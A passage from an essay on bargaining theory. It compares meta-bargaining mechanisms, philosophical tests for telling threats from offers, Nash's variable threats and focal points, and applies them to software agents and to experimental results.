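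Other economists looked for a compromise between the two standards. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, raise the disagreement point at each stage, so that the parties bargain over less and less until they reach an efficient deal. One natural way to do this is to guarantee each party the smaller of the amounts the two solutions give it. A is then sure of 50 units and B of 33.3, which leaves 16.7 to divide. Either party could use all of the remainder, so both solutions now recommend splitting it evenly, and the dispute ends after one step at 58.3/41.7.

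In this version, A gains 8.3 units by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky rather than Nash, whatever B does, and B likewise gains 8.3 by naming Nash. Each therefore has reason to name only its favourite. If the parties may name other solutions, each will look for one that favours it even more, and the compromise will depend on which solutions are allowed.

Peris, Subiza and Marco (1995), in *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, also proposed a compromise between two views of a just outcome, derived from its own axioms. The same three economists later devised a mechanism called Unanimous-Concession. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012; journal version 2020) shows that this mechanism arrives at the Nash solution when the parties hold "dual egalitarian criteria", a matched pair of views about what treating people equally means. Parties who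 start from other standards may reach a different solution.

### Choosing among the mechanisms

The next table lists the results for the 100-unit example. The Anbarci and Yi row uses the version just described, with A naming Kalai–Smorodinsky and B naming Nash.

| Mechanism | What it selects | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Damme, Trockel | Nash solution | 50 | 50 |
| Chun, as repaired by Naeve-Steinweg | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 66.7 | 33.3 |
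| Naeve-Steinweg's other variant of Chun's | Equal-gain solution | 50 | 50 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's averaging mechanism | Discrete Raiffa solution | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Anbarci and Yi | A compromise that depends on the solutions named | 58.3 | 41.7 |

A party that can work out the right-hand columns has no reason to be neutral about which mechanism in the left-hand column is used. A prefers Chun's mechanism and B prefers van Damme's or Trockel's, so they are still 16.7 units apart, as they were when they argued about the solutions themselves. If everyone can foresee that a mechanism leads to the Nash solution, proposing it amounts to proposing the Nash solution.

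A and B could try to settle this with a mechanism for choosing mechanisms. Suppose they use van Damme's ceilings again, but each now names a mechanism instead of a solution. A names Chun's, which gives A 66.7, and B names van Damme's, which gives B 50. They lower the ceilings and run both mechanisms on the deals that remain. Chun's gives A the Kalai–Smorodinsky share of each smaller problem, which is 57.1, then 53.3, then 51.6. These are the same numbers as before, and B wins. If they used Chun's approach at the upper level instead, A would win for the same reason. Adding levels doesn't bring the parties closer, because the rule at the top determines the outcome and each side knows which rule it wants there.

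In this case, the options stay equally far apart at every level. As suggested earlier, the race might do less harm at each higher level if the options were closer together there.

A and B would both still rather use any of these mechanisms than clash. In the game over standards, a clash under graduated acceptance gave A 41.7 units and B 29.2 on average, and every row of the table gives both of them more. But if A first binds itself to take part only in Chun's mechanism, B does better to accept 33.3 than to clash, and if B first binds itself to van Damme's, A does better to accept 50. Committing first is therefore an advantage again, this time in the choice of mechanism.

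A mechanism can end the dispute if the parties accepted it before they knew how much they would lose by it. Two laboratories that expect to share computers for years, and to be in A's position about as often as in B's, lose little by agreeing to van Damme's procedure or Chun's, and gain a way to settle each case without a fight. A mechanism can also work when the parties care more about having a settled procedure than about the units at stake, or when an outsider such as an arbitrator imposes one. None of this applies to agents who meet once, after each has learned which side it is on.

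### Whether one mechanism is better than the others

A defender of meta-bargaining could reply that some mechanisms are better than others, and that reasonable parties would settle on the best. Avoiding waste seems a fair test, since neither A nor B wants to throw units away, but it doesn't help them choose between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. By that test, van Damme's and Chun's original mechanisms were both faulty, but Naeve-Steinweg repaired them, and each still leads to the same solution as before.

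Simplicity is a less certain guide. Van Damme's procedure takes infinitely many rounds to reach a deal that the parties could find in one step by maximizing a product. If simplicity were the criterion, they could judge the solutions by it directly and skip the mechanism. Tossing a coin between the two solutions is simpler than anything in the table, and gives A 58.3 units on average. But A and B would both have to accept the coin toss, and B could ask why Kalai–Smorodinsky should get a 50% chance.

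A more serious argument for the Nash solution uses weaker axioms. People who reject the solution usually reject independence of irrelevant alternatives because, as *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) explains, the axiom requires the same choice even when losing some deals has greatly changed the balance of bargaining power. Van Damme showed that a much weaker condition, which he called recursivity, can replace it. B can therefore tell A that the case for Nash no longer depends on the axiom A dislikes.

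This does put some pressure on A, since a weaker condition rules out less and is harder to reject. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets van Damme's other four conditions, and only the Nash solution meets all five, so Kalai–Smorodinsky must violate recursivity. Anyone more confident in Kalai–Smorodinsky than in recursivity can give up recursivity. Weakening the axioms further doesn't help B either, because axioms that both sides can accept tend to allow both sides' preferred solutions. The 2025 paper, for example, keeps the basic axioms that many well-known solutions share, adds a weakened form of independence, and obtains a general class of solutions instead of one.

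*Bargaining via Weber's law* (Allahverdyan, 2024) finds a similar pattern by a different method. It starts from the psychological finding that how much people notice a change depends on its size relative to what they already have. One or both players use this to set lower and upper limits on utility, then they continue bargaining between those limits. The outcomes are efficient, symmetric and independent of the utility scales. Repeating the procedure leads some players to the Nash solution, without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, and leads others to different solutions, so the players' sensitivity to small changes affects which solution they reach.

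### The claim that Nash's solution is the stable one

Nash offered a reason for his solution that doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness. In his 1953 demand game, two players state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Almost any efficient split is an equilibrium, since a player facing a demand of 33.3 out of 100 can do no better than ask for 66.7. To narrow these down, Nash smoothed the game so that demands slightly over the limit still have some chance of success. As the smoothing shrinks towards zero, only the Nash solution remains.

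Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, found that the smoothing had symmetry built into it. They replaced the product a × b with a weighted product, a^α × b^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1, and adjusted the smoothing to match. The surviving split then maximizes the weighted product. Each efficient equilibrium survives for exactly one value of α, and the equal-weight solution is no more stable than the others.

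In the 100-unit example, a weight of two-thirds for A selects 66.7/33.3, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. The adjusted smoothing assumes that A is more confident than B that demands slightly over the limit would succeed. Duman and Trockel argue that equal confidence is also an assumption, and that the symmetry postulate needs its own justification, such as equity or justice. B can hardly cite the stability of the Nash solution as neutral evidence if B must first settle how the two sides ought to be treated.

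### What the parties have to know about each other

The calculations so far assume it is known that B has only 50 hours of work to run. B has a reason to hide this if it can, because under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution it gets 33.3 units if it admits that it can use only 50, and 50 units if it pretends that it can use all 100.

Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, studied games for dividing a cake in which the outcome has to emerge from the players' own choices, whatever their preferences. He asked how narrow a set of outcomes such a game can produce if it treats the players symmetrically and wastes nothing. He found that the narrowest set contains every efficient deal that gives each player at least half of the best it could get. In the 100-unit example, those minimums are 50 for A and 25 for B, so the set runs from 50/50 to 75/25 and includes both rival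 solutions. Such a game can therefore rule out extreme demands, but it doesn't settle A and B's disagreement over which solution to use.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, try to find a common scale for the two sides' preferences. In their leading example, two Roman consuls have to agree on a single decision, with a random default if they fail. Echenique and Núñez rate each option by how likely the default is to leave each consul worse off. Unlike utilities, these probabilities can be compared across people. The paper also gives a bargaining procedure that leads to the resulting compromise rule.

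The scale is neutral only if the default is. Suppose that if bargaining fails, a computer picks A's share at random between 0 and 100. A 50/50 split then gives each side a 50 per cent chance that the default would have been worse, so a compromise that equalizes these chances settles on that split. If the computer picks only among splits that waste nothing, A's share falls between 50 and 100, and the chances are equal at 75/25. Changing the default therefore shifts the split by 25 units, more than the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The approach gives an answer where the default is fixed and known, as it may be between consuls, but where the parties can argue about the default, they have one more thing to bargain over.

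### Software agents

Programs could easily run van Damme's procedure. In the 100-unit example, the claims are within a fortieth of a unit of each other after ten rounds, and two agents that can read each other's code could finish in a fraction of a second. Getting both agents to accept the procedure is harder.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* points out that researchers usually test cooperation between learning agents in settings with one cooperative outcome that all the agents can agree on. Many real situations have several, and the agents rank them differently. In the paper's experiments, learning algorithms that normally produce cooperation failed to do so when the agents could settle on competing norms. The paper proposes norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances, and agents with these policies cooperated significantly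 more.

This flexibility solves the problem when two agents have merely learned different habits, but it is riskier against an agent that chose its norm to get a better deal. If A will follow either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky and B will follow only Nash, they cooperate, and A gets 50 every time. A designer who expects to meet agents like A therefore has a reason to build one like B. This incentive is the third premise of the argument that the race moves up a level.

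In the discussion under *Cooperative Oracles*, a commenter suggested an idea close to van Damme's. When several outcomes lie in every agent's fair set, the agents would apply their notions of fairness again to those outcomes, and repeat this until nothing changed. Someone objected that the original set contained every combination of the players' available actions, so each player could rule out outcomes by its own choice of action. Players may lose that ability once the set has been trimmed, so the second round could leave no outcome that all of them accept. This difficulty arises for agents that can affect each other without consent, like the drivers in Chicken, but not for van Damme's parties, whose joint deals take effect only if both consent.

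## Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that ignores threats needs to know which proposals are threats, though unlike an agent that refuses unfair demands, it doesn't need to know how to divide ten dollars fairly. Philosophers usually identify threats by comparing a proposal with a baseline, such as the recipient's situation beforehand. They have suggested several baselines, and the same proposal can be a threat relative to one and an offer relative to another.

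### Nozick's account

Philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion set the terms of the modern discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A if P wants to prevent A, P tells Q that P will respond to A with a consequence that makes A less attractive than not doing it, and Q believes P and refrains from A partly to make that consequence less likely.

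A robber and a salesman both try to change what people do by attaching consequences to their choices, so that alone doesn't distinguish a threat from an offer. The method in the encyclopedia entry is to write the proposal as two conditionals, one for each choice open to the recipient, and compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. If a passerby keeps her money, the robber will harm her. Normally nobody harms her for keeping it, so she would be worse off than the baseline, and the robber is making a threat. If a customer keeps his money, the salesman will not give him a holiday. Normally people don't get free holidays, so the customer would be no worse off than the baseline, and the salesman is making an offer.

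Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Nozick distinguished what usually happens from what morality requires. The two baselines give the same answer about the robber but different answers about Nozick's slave-owner, who beats his slave every morning for no reason and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. Relative to what usually happens, the proposal is an offer, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off. Relative to what morality requires, it is a threat, because the owner should not beat him at all.

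*Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, applies the question to another of Nozick's cases, in which someone will rescue a drowning man for a price. The rescuer is threatening to let the man drown if people in the area normally rescue swimmers for free, but is making an offer if they normally leave swimmers to drown.

Where the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not being beaten, so his owner's proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses a case in which this rule selects the other baseline. A drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Zimmerman supposes that in the morally required outcome the addict gets no drug. The addict would rather have his usual deal, so the new demand is a threat.

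If agents ignore threats, this rule favours the recipient, because the recipient always gets the baseline under which more proposals count as threats. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would like pay without work and customers would like free electricity. On Gorr's view, an employer who warns that shirkers will be fired, or a utility that warns it will cut off customers who don't pay, would therefore be making a coercive threat.

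### What would happen without the proposer

According to the same course's handout on Harry Frankfurt, also called *Coercion* (2026), he compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. He thought the expected course of events was the wrong comparison. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making a poorer offer. His customers can walk away and be as well off as if he had never opened his shop.

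Frankfurt made an exception for people in the proposer's power. If someone needs a thing badly, cannot readily get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair price for it, refusing to provide it can be a threat. Under this exception, whether the rescuer is threatening the drowning man depends on what a fair price for a rescue is, so the definition of a threat needs a fairness standard.

Zimmerman wanted a definition of coercion that did not depend on prior rights and wrongs. Otherwise, he argued, the old dispute over whether capitalist wages are coercive would only be a dispute about whether capitalism is just. He kept the expected course of events as the baseline and accepted that the slave-owner makes a genuine offer. But he counted an offer as coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point that the proposer actively prevents. The slave-owner's offer is coercive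 because the slave would rather be free and the owner stops him from leaving.

In one of Zimmerman's examples, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and then offers him a bad job there. A second factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Both exploit the worker, but in Zimmerman's view only the kidnapper coerces him. He also considers it coercion when someone secretly removes the life-jacket from a non-swimmer's boat and, after the boat capsizes, sells him a rescue for his life savings.

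An editor tested the account with two cases about a car. In one, P steals Q's car and offers to return it if Q does a chore. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P, who takes it back years later and makes the same offer. In both cases, P has removed Q from a situation Q preferred, and the only important difference is who owns the car. Zimmerman was not sure whether the second offer was coercive, and said that we might have to reject some intuitions in favor of the theory.

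### What the proposer owes

Alan Wertheimer accepted a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer will make a recipient who refuses worse off than they ought to be, often by violating a right. The threat is coercive only if it also leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener notes that defenders of moral accounts like the results these accounts give in ordinary cases. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing an employee, while one who threatens to fire an employee for neglecting their duties is not.

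Two agents could both adopt Wertheimer's definition and still disagree about what they owe each other. This table applies the three baselines to the cases discussed so far, assuming that the slave would be free if his owner did not exist and that the addict has no other supplier.

| Proposal | Against what was expected | Against the proposer's absence | Against what the proposer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
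| Robber: your money or your life | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Slave-owner: do this, or I beat you as usual | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Rescuer: pay me, or I let you drown | Offer, if free rescue is rare | Offer | Threat, if rescue is a duty |
| Drug supplier: do this task too, or no dose | Threat | Offer | Offer |

### Threats, warnings and purposes

Another approach is to look at the proposer's reasons instead of the recipient's position. Parfit considered someone who says he will do something unless you comply. He called the statement a warning if doing it would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. In his example of the man with a bomb on a desert island, the man is a threat-fulfiller. The victim escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him.

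Someone who ignores threats should still pay attention to warnings. If a neighbour says he will sell his field to a quarry unless you buy it, and he would profit from the sale, ignoring him will not stop him from selling.

Under Samin's guide to responding to threats, a commenter proposed a similar rule. If the speaker would be no worse off carrying out the statement than if he had never made it, he is only promising to do what suits him. Samin agreed, but added that it is still a threat if someone gave the speaker that preference in order to influence you. In the philosophical literature, Grant Lamond takes a similar view. He thinks the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something because the other person does not want it done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people sometimes disadvantage each other on purpose without needing any special justification,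 as when a host seats a social rival between two bores at dinner.

The handout on Nozick distinguishes several cases in which an employer says the plant will close if the workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if it would rather stay open and commits to closing only to influence the vote. It is giving a warning if it would close anyway and is only informing people. In another case, which *Coercion* marks as disputed, the employer would prefer to close and announces the closure in order to influence the vote. Under the forum proposal, this is a warning, because the plant would close whether or not the announcement influenced anyone.

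The forum proposal is harder to apply in other ordinary cases. A landlord might say he will evict a tenant who stops paying. If he can let the flat to somebody else at the same rent, he gains from the eviction itself, and his statement is a warning. In a town full of empty flats, eviction may bring him only legal fees. He would then evict only to keep his other tenants paying, which makes the statement a threat. The lease and the landlord's words are the same in both cases, and a tenant who ignored him would lose his home in either.

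A government spends money to imprison people who don't pay tax, and it does so to make people pay, so this is a threat by the proposed test. Samin granted that taxes somewhat resemble threats, but he did not think they were clearly unfair, since people want everyone to pay so that good governments can work. This is a reasonable defence of taxes, but it relies on a judgement of fairness, which defining threats by their purpose should have made unnecessary.

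The same test separates two purposes of criminal punishment. Samin thought it made sense to lock people up to keep them from committing more crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A single prison sentence often serves both purposes. A commenter objected that even a clever individual shouldn't ignore the state's threats, because the state gains by punishing him to discourage others.

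Strikers give up wages to influence their employer, so a strike is also a threat by this test, but leaving for a better job is not. An employer that ignored threats would refuse to bargain with strikers however badly it paid them. The strikers could answer that a strike leaves the employer roughly where it would be if they had never worked there.

In the Ultimatum game, Ann turns down four dollars out of ten, which she would otherwise accept, only so that proposers will not claim six. Her refusal leaves both her and the proposer worse off, so it is a threat in Parfit's sense. If Bob is a proposer who ignores threats, he will go on claiming six. Agents therefore cannot refuse unfair demands and also ignore each other's threats unless their definition of a threat excludes some refusals to deal.

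Purposes are also hard to observe. Zimmerman compared two prosecutors who charge a suspect with trafficking heroin and later offer to let him plead guilty to possession. One has a strong case and thinks of the bargain only after bringing the charge, while the other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into a plea. Zimmerman thought only the second prosecutor's offer was coercive, but the suspect sees the same charge and offer from both. A suspect whose policy was to ignore threats would have to guess the prosecutor's motive, and the second prosecutor gains by hiding his.

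### A service that stops being free

Suppose that B has 50 while A provides a service for free, and would have 30 if A had never existed. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) A now asks for 15 to continue, so B ends up with 35 by paying and 30 by refusing. Whether this is a threat or an offer depends on how the outcome B likes less, the 30 from refusing, compares with the baseline. A is making a threat if the baseline is the status quo, since refusing leaves B 20 worse off. If the baseline is A's absence, A is making an offer, since B loses nothing by refusing and gains 5 by paying.

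Whether A is making a threat by saying it will stop the service depends on the test we use. If we judge by what A owes, the answer depends on what A promised. If we judge by A's purpose, it depends on whether A gains or loses money by running the service. If the service costs A 5 to run, A would gladly stop anyway and is giving a warning. If A earns 5 from it through advertising, stopping would hurt both sides, so A is making a threat.

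If B ignores threats and uses the status quo as its baseline, B refuses to pay, A stops the service, and they lose 20 between them. The deadlock is worse when each does something for the other. Suppose that B does free repairs for A, which give A 40 instead of 30. When A demands payment, B replies that the repairs will end unless the service stays free. Each side treats what it receives as part of the status quo, and what it gives as a favour it may withdraw. A therefore sees its own demand as an offer and B's answer as a threat, while B sees the reverse. Each ignores the other's threat and withdraws its own favour, so A falls from 40 to 30 and B from 50 to 30.

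Agents that used graduated acceptance instead of ignoring threats entirely would still need a fair price for the service, and that price is zero if B is entitled to the status quo.

### Fixing the baseline before talks begin

The choice of baseline decides whether B owes A 15, so each has a reason to settle it early, which creates a commitment race over baselines. A can say from the start that the service is only a trial. B can ask for a written promise, or build its business around the service and later point to years of reliance. If A first commits to stopping the service unless B pays, a best-responding B pays, because 35 is more than 30. If B first commits to never paying for something that was free, a best-responding A keeps the service running for free, as long as A earns anything from it.

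Even if everyone accepts the status quo as the baseline, either side can also change the status quo before making its proposal. A can stop the service in January without asking for anything and propose in June to restore it for 15. By June the status quo is 30, so the proposal counts as an offer. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who does this by taking away his subjects' civil liberties and returning them bit by bit as rewards for disagreeable tasks.

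Suppose instead that the baseline is what B would have if A walked away now. A can then buy the only other supplier and close it, which lowers B's fallback from 30 to 10, and any fee up to 40 counts as an offer. Zimmerman was inclined to say that a man who quietly corners the market in penicillin coerces his customers, while one whose rivals' stocks are destroyed by accident only exploits them.

Preparation can also change the result of the test of purpose. If A finds another customer who will pay 10 for the same capacity, A makes money by stopping the service for B, and what would have been a threat becomes a warning. A may have signed the contract with the new customer as ordinary business, or to gain leverage over B.

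Zimmerman's condition would make A's proposal coercive after the withdrawal or the buy-out, and Samin's proviso would expose the contract if A signed it for leverage. But to apply these tests, B has to know what A did and, for the contract, why. This is harder to establish the earlier A acts and the more its actions resemble ordinary business.

### Nash's variable threats

In Nash's 1950 model, the disagreement point was given, but in his 1953 paper, which contains his demand game, he let the parties choose it. Each party first picks a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree, and each learns the other's choice. They then play the demand game, and if their demands are incompatible, each carries out its threat. Nash observed that a threatener generally wouldn't want to carry out its threat for its own sake, so he assumed a mechanism that forces both sides to do so.

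Whatever threats the parties choose, the payoffs from carrying them out become the disagreement point, and Nash's solution then picks the deal. The parties can work this out beforehand, so they choose threats for their effect on the settlement. If they can divide a total S freely in money that both value at face amount, and their disagreement payoffs are d_A and d_B, the solution maximizes (x − d_A)(S − x − d_B), where x is A's share. This gives

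x = (S + d_A − d_B)/2.

A threat that lowers both disagreement payoffs therefore helps A if it lowers B's by more.

In the example with the service and the repairs, S is 90. Suppose A could also sabotage B's equipment after stopping the service, which would leave B with 15 instead of 30 and reduce A's payoff by 5. The next table gives the settlement for each pair of threats, with A's share first.

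| If talks fail | B continues the repairs | B stops the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| A continues the service | 40, 50 | 35, 55 |
| A stops the service | 50, 40 | 45, 45 |
| A stops the service and sabotages B | 55, 35 | 50, 40 |

Threatening sabotage is A's best choice whatever B does, and B's best choice is to threaten to stop the repairs. They settle at 50 for A and 40 for B. No sabotage takes place, but A gets 10 units more than under the original arrangement and B gets 10 fewer.

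Even if A and B had both accepted Nash's solution from the start, they could still be 10 units apart because they disagreed about the disagreement point. B gets 50 if that point is the existing arrangement, 45 if it is a clean break, and 40 if it comes from the threats they would choose. Neither gains by going first, since each has one best threat whatever the other does. But having a more damaging threat available does help, so A has a reason to acquire the means of sabotage before talks begin.

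### A baseline that everyone could accept

The strongest candidate for the starting point is what each side would have if the other had never existed. In the table, each side then starts from 30 and settles for 45. Neither A nor B can improve its position by thinking of a more damaging threat, because a side that never existed could not have sabotaged the other.

Defenders of ignoring threats also argue for drawing the line here because someone who receives a good offer is glad of the meeting and will help to bring about more like it, while a victim of extortion would rather it had never happened. They conclude that an agent gains by being able to respond to offers, but that being able to respond to threats only attracts them. It would do better to be as unresponsive to threats as a rock, which nobody tries to threaten.

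Yudkowsky compared two ways of putting pressure on someone who is negotiating over an artwork. Suppose the deal is worth $1 million to this person, and they value their own life at $1 billion. Refusing the deal with a probability of 10 per cent and shooting the person with a probability of 0.01 per cent would each cost them $100,000 on average. He thinks an agent should treat the two differently, because shooting the person, unlike refusing the deal, leaves them worse off than if the negotiators had never met.

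This baseline handles several of the earlier cases well. Ann's refusal isn't a threat, because it leaves Bob with nothing, which is what he would have had without her. The baseline also classes A's demand for a fee as an offer and sabotage as a threat. B may still think 15 is too much for the service, but if they disagree over the fee, A and B together lose at most the 20 units that the service is worth.

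The drowning man's case is harder. He would die without the rescuer, so a demand for his life savings counts as an offer. He can still refuse it as unfair, but then he needs a fairness standard again. The slave's case depends on which owners one imagines away. If this owner had never existed, another might have bought the slave and beaten him just as often, in which case the proposal would be an offer. It counts as a threat only if one removes every possible owner.

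A second objection concerns reliance. Suppose B sold its own equipment when A's free service began and would now have only 10 if A stopped. Using a world in which A never existed as the baseline protects B, because B would still have 30 there. But the parties then have to agree on what would have happened without A, and A can claim that B would have sold the equipment anyway.

The rule also fails for things that neither side made. In the shared computer example, A would have all 100 hours if B didn't exist, and B would have the 50 it can use if A didn't exist. These baselines total 150 hours, but the machine has only 100. When both want the same hour, whichever side uses it leaves the other worse off than it would be alone, so each could see the other's ordinary work as a threat.

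The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke dealt with a similar problem for land and other natural resources. He argued that people were entitled to what they had laboured to create, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this condition as a kind of baseline for judging coercive arrangements. It helps when a resource is plentiful, but A and B have 150 hours of work for a machine that can do 100. They can't tell which of them is taking too much until they have agreed on how many hours each may use.

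## Whether focal points settle the standard

In the game over standards, A and B do well if they hold the same standard, and they waste units if each holds its own favourite. Schelling thought people often solve problems like this without talking, because one outcome stands out.

### How a focal point could stop the race

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined two army commanders who would each rather stop advancing than fight. If a river runs between them, each can guess that the other will stop there and expects him to stop there too. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, because it guides each person's guess about what the other expects of him. A focal point doesn't have to be fair. The river may leave one army with most of the good land, but the other army's commander is still better off stopping, since going further means a battle.

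*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) surveys the experiments on this idea. It separates focal points that come from the payoffs, such as an equal split, from those that come from labels, such as an option's name or its place on a map. People may choose an equal split because they like equality, but hardly anyone prefers an option because it is called X. Labels therefore give a cleaner test of whether salience alone leads people to the same choice.

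Suppose everyone sees the Nash solution as the obvious standard. A expects every B to hold it, so A gets 50 units by holding it too and only 41.7 by insisting on Kalai–Smorodinsky. A then has no reason to lock in another standard. The two sides also don't need a procedure for choosing among standards, so the race over standards doesn't shift to a race over procedures.

This works only if B keeps to the obvious standard after learning that A has locked in a different one. By the earlier thresholds for graduated acceptance, a focal point at the Nash solution restrains A only if about two-thirds of the Bs stand by it, and one at Kalai–Smorodinsky restrains B only if about four-fifths of the As do. Agents therefore have to refuse demands that exceed the focal standard, as well as expect others to use it.

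### Equal splits and correct answers

Some people who think agents will arrive at one standard point to the equal split, which stands out to almost anyone. Others think sufficiently capable agents would all work out the same standard by reasoning.

An equal split takes no calculation, and an agent can adopt it before knowing whom it will meet. When Ann and Bob divide ten dollars, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions all give them five each, so they have no reason to race over which of these standards to use. In experiments on the Ultimatum game, half is often the most common offer. Isoni and colleagues think the salience of the equal split probably contributes to this, but note that proposers may also dislike inequality, feel guilty about a low offer or follow a social norm.

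The argument from reasoning doesn't need any outcome to be conspicuous. If there is a correct theory of bargaining, each agent can work it out alone, as two strangers can get the same answer to a sum, and each knows that the other can too. Yudkowsky relies on something like this when he expects the sound version of the reasoning behind graduated acceptance to cover every case.

If he is right, an agent could also commit early without choosing a standard. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post on commitment races proposed binding oneself to whatever the best game theory turns out to be, with a current best guess as the default and a clause for correcting mistakes. The commenter acknowledged that another agent may simulate this one for only a hundred steps and never learn that it corrected its mistake on the next. Another commenter suggested that agents promise to agree on a model of the world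 when they meet and then apply a bargaining solution to it, but conceded that they would still have to settle which solutions are acceptable. Kokotajlo liked the idea of giving an agent a module that weighs arguments for departing from its default. He added that the module should reason about focal points and universal principles and ignore which conclusion would benefit the agent most, since otherwise it would itself be a bully or a coward.

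### Several kinds of equality

DiGiovanni objected to both arguments in a reply to Yudkowsky. Mutual cooperation stands out in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the game is symmetric, but he noted that someone could still submit a program that insists on a biased coin toss and leaves the other player barely better off than if both had defected. He wrote that several outcomes look fair in asymmetric games, and that each can serve as a focal point.

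The 100-unit example has at least three focal points, and each treats the two sides equally in some respect. A has 100 hours of work and B has 50.

| What the parties equalize | Hours for A | Hours for B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours received | 50 | 50 |
| Fraction of their work done | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Hours of work left undone | 75 | 25 |

Telling A and B to treat each other equally doesn't help them choose a row. B will find the top row most natural, and A can defend either of the others.

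### Whether capable agents would converge

DiGiovanni is sympathetic to the view that questions about rationality have correct answers. But he thinks agents might not converge on those answers, because well-informed people still disagree about what "winning" means in decision theory thought experiments.

In Newcomb's problem, the best known example, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take one box nearly always end up richer. People who take both reply that the million is already there or not, so taking the open box as well gets them an extra thousand dollars either way. In the same discussion, Dai observed that most philosophers seem to favour taking both boxes, while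 AI alignment researchers tend to take one.

The disagreement extends to threats. Later in Parfit's story of the man with a bomb on a desert island, the victim has become someone who always ignores threats. The man forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. Samin, who recommends that an agent follow the policy it would want others to predict, would tell the victim to refuse. Both men understand the argument but disagree about whether a good policy justifies the act it requires.

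Human disagreement is weak evidence about much more capable agents, which might settle what people can't. But some disagreement may not depend on ability. People who follow the proofs agree on which axioms the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy, yet they still prefer different axioms. Even a complete decision theory might leave that choice open. Agents that would eventually converge may also commit to a standard before they finish thinking, as Kokotajlo feared. An agent that has finished still has to believe that the other has reached the same answer.

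### Equal chances against equal money

Experiments on people can show what happens when two kinds of equality conflict. In a series that Roth and several co-authors began in 1979, two players had a fixed time to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a cash prize, and each player's prize could be a different size. If the players failed to agree, neither got anything.

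This design removes the usual uncertainty about how much people value money. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so one can count winning the prize as 1 and winning nothing as 0. Then 40 tickets are worth 0.4 to any player who cares only about his own winnings. The possible utilities are symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 50 tickets, no matter how unequal the prizes are. The equal-gain solution, measured in dollars, gives more tickets to the player with the smaller prize.

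In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe the 1979 experiment. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so a 75/25 division of the tickets would give each player an expected 94 cents. Eight pairs in which each player knew only his own prize divided the tickets almost evenly. In the eleven pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets on average, short of the 50 more needed for equal expected winnings. The divisions also varied much more among these pairs. When both prizes were a dollar and the players could divide the tickets however they liked, every pair split them evenly, whatever the players knew.

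Roth and Malouf also review a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen that resembles the dispute between A and B. Pairs of students sat at a table and divided a dollar, but one of the two could take no more than 60 cents. Kalai–Smorodinsky would give 62.5 cents to the unrestricted player and 37.5 to the other, while Nash would give 50 to each. All ten pairs split the dollar evenly, which is what B would want. But they don't seem to have been following Nash, because ten other pairs departed from it when they divided 60 poker chips worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. Nash's solution is 30 chips each, but every pair gave 40 to the first player and 20 to the second, so both earned 40 cents.

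By splitting the money equally, these pairs earned 80 cents in total instead of the 90 they would have earned with 30 chips each. *Focality and Equality Efficiency Tradeoffs in Bargaining* points out that in most of the experiments where equal money proved a powerful focal point, it also gave the largest total. In another study in Isoni and colleagues' survey, players who could not communicate chose between payoffs of 7 and 6 and payoffs of 6 and 6. Only 60 per cent chose 7 and 6, though it left neither player worse off. At that rate, two players picked at random would match 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than by tossing coins.

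### Who knows about the second standard

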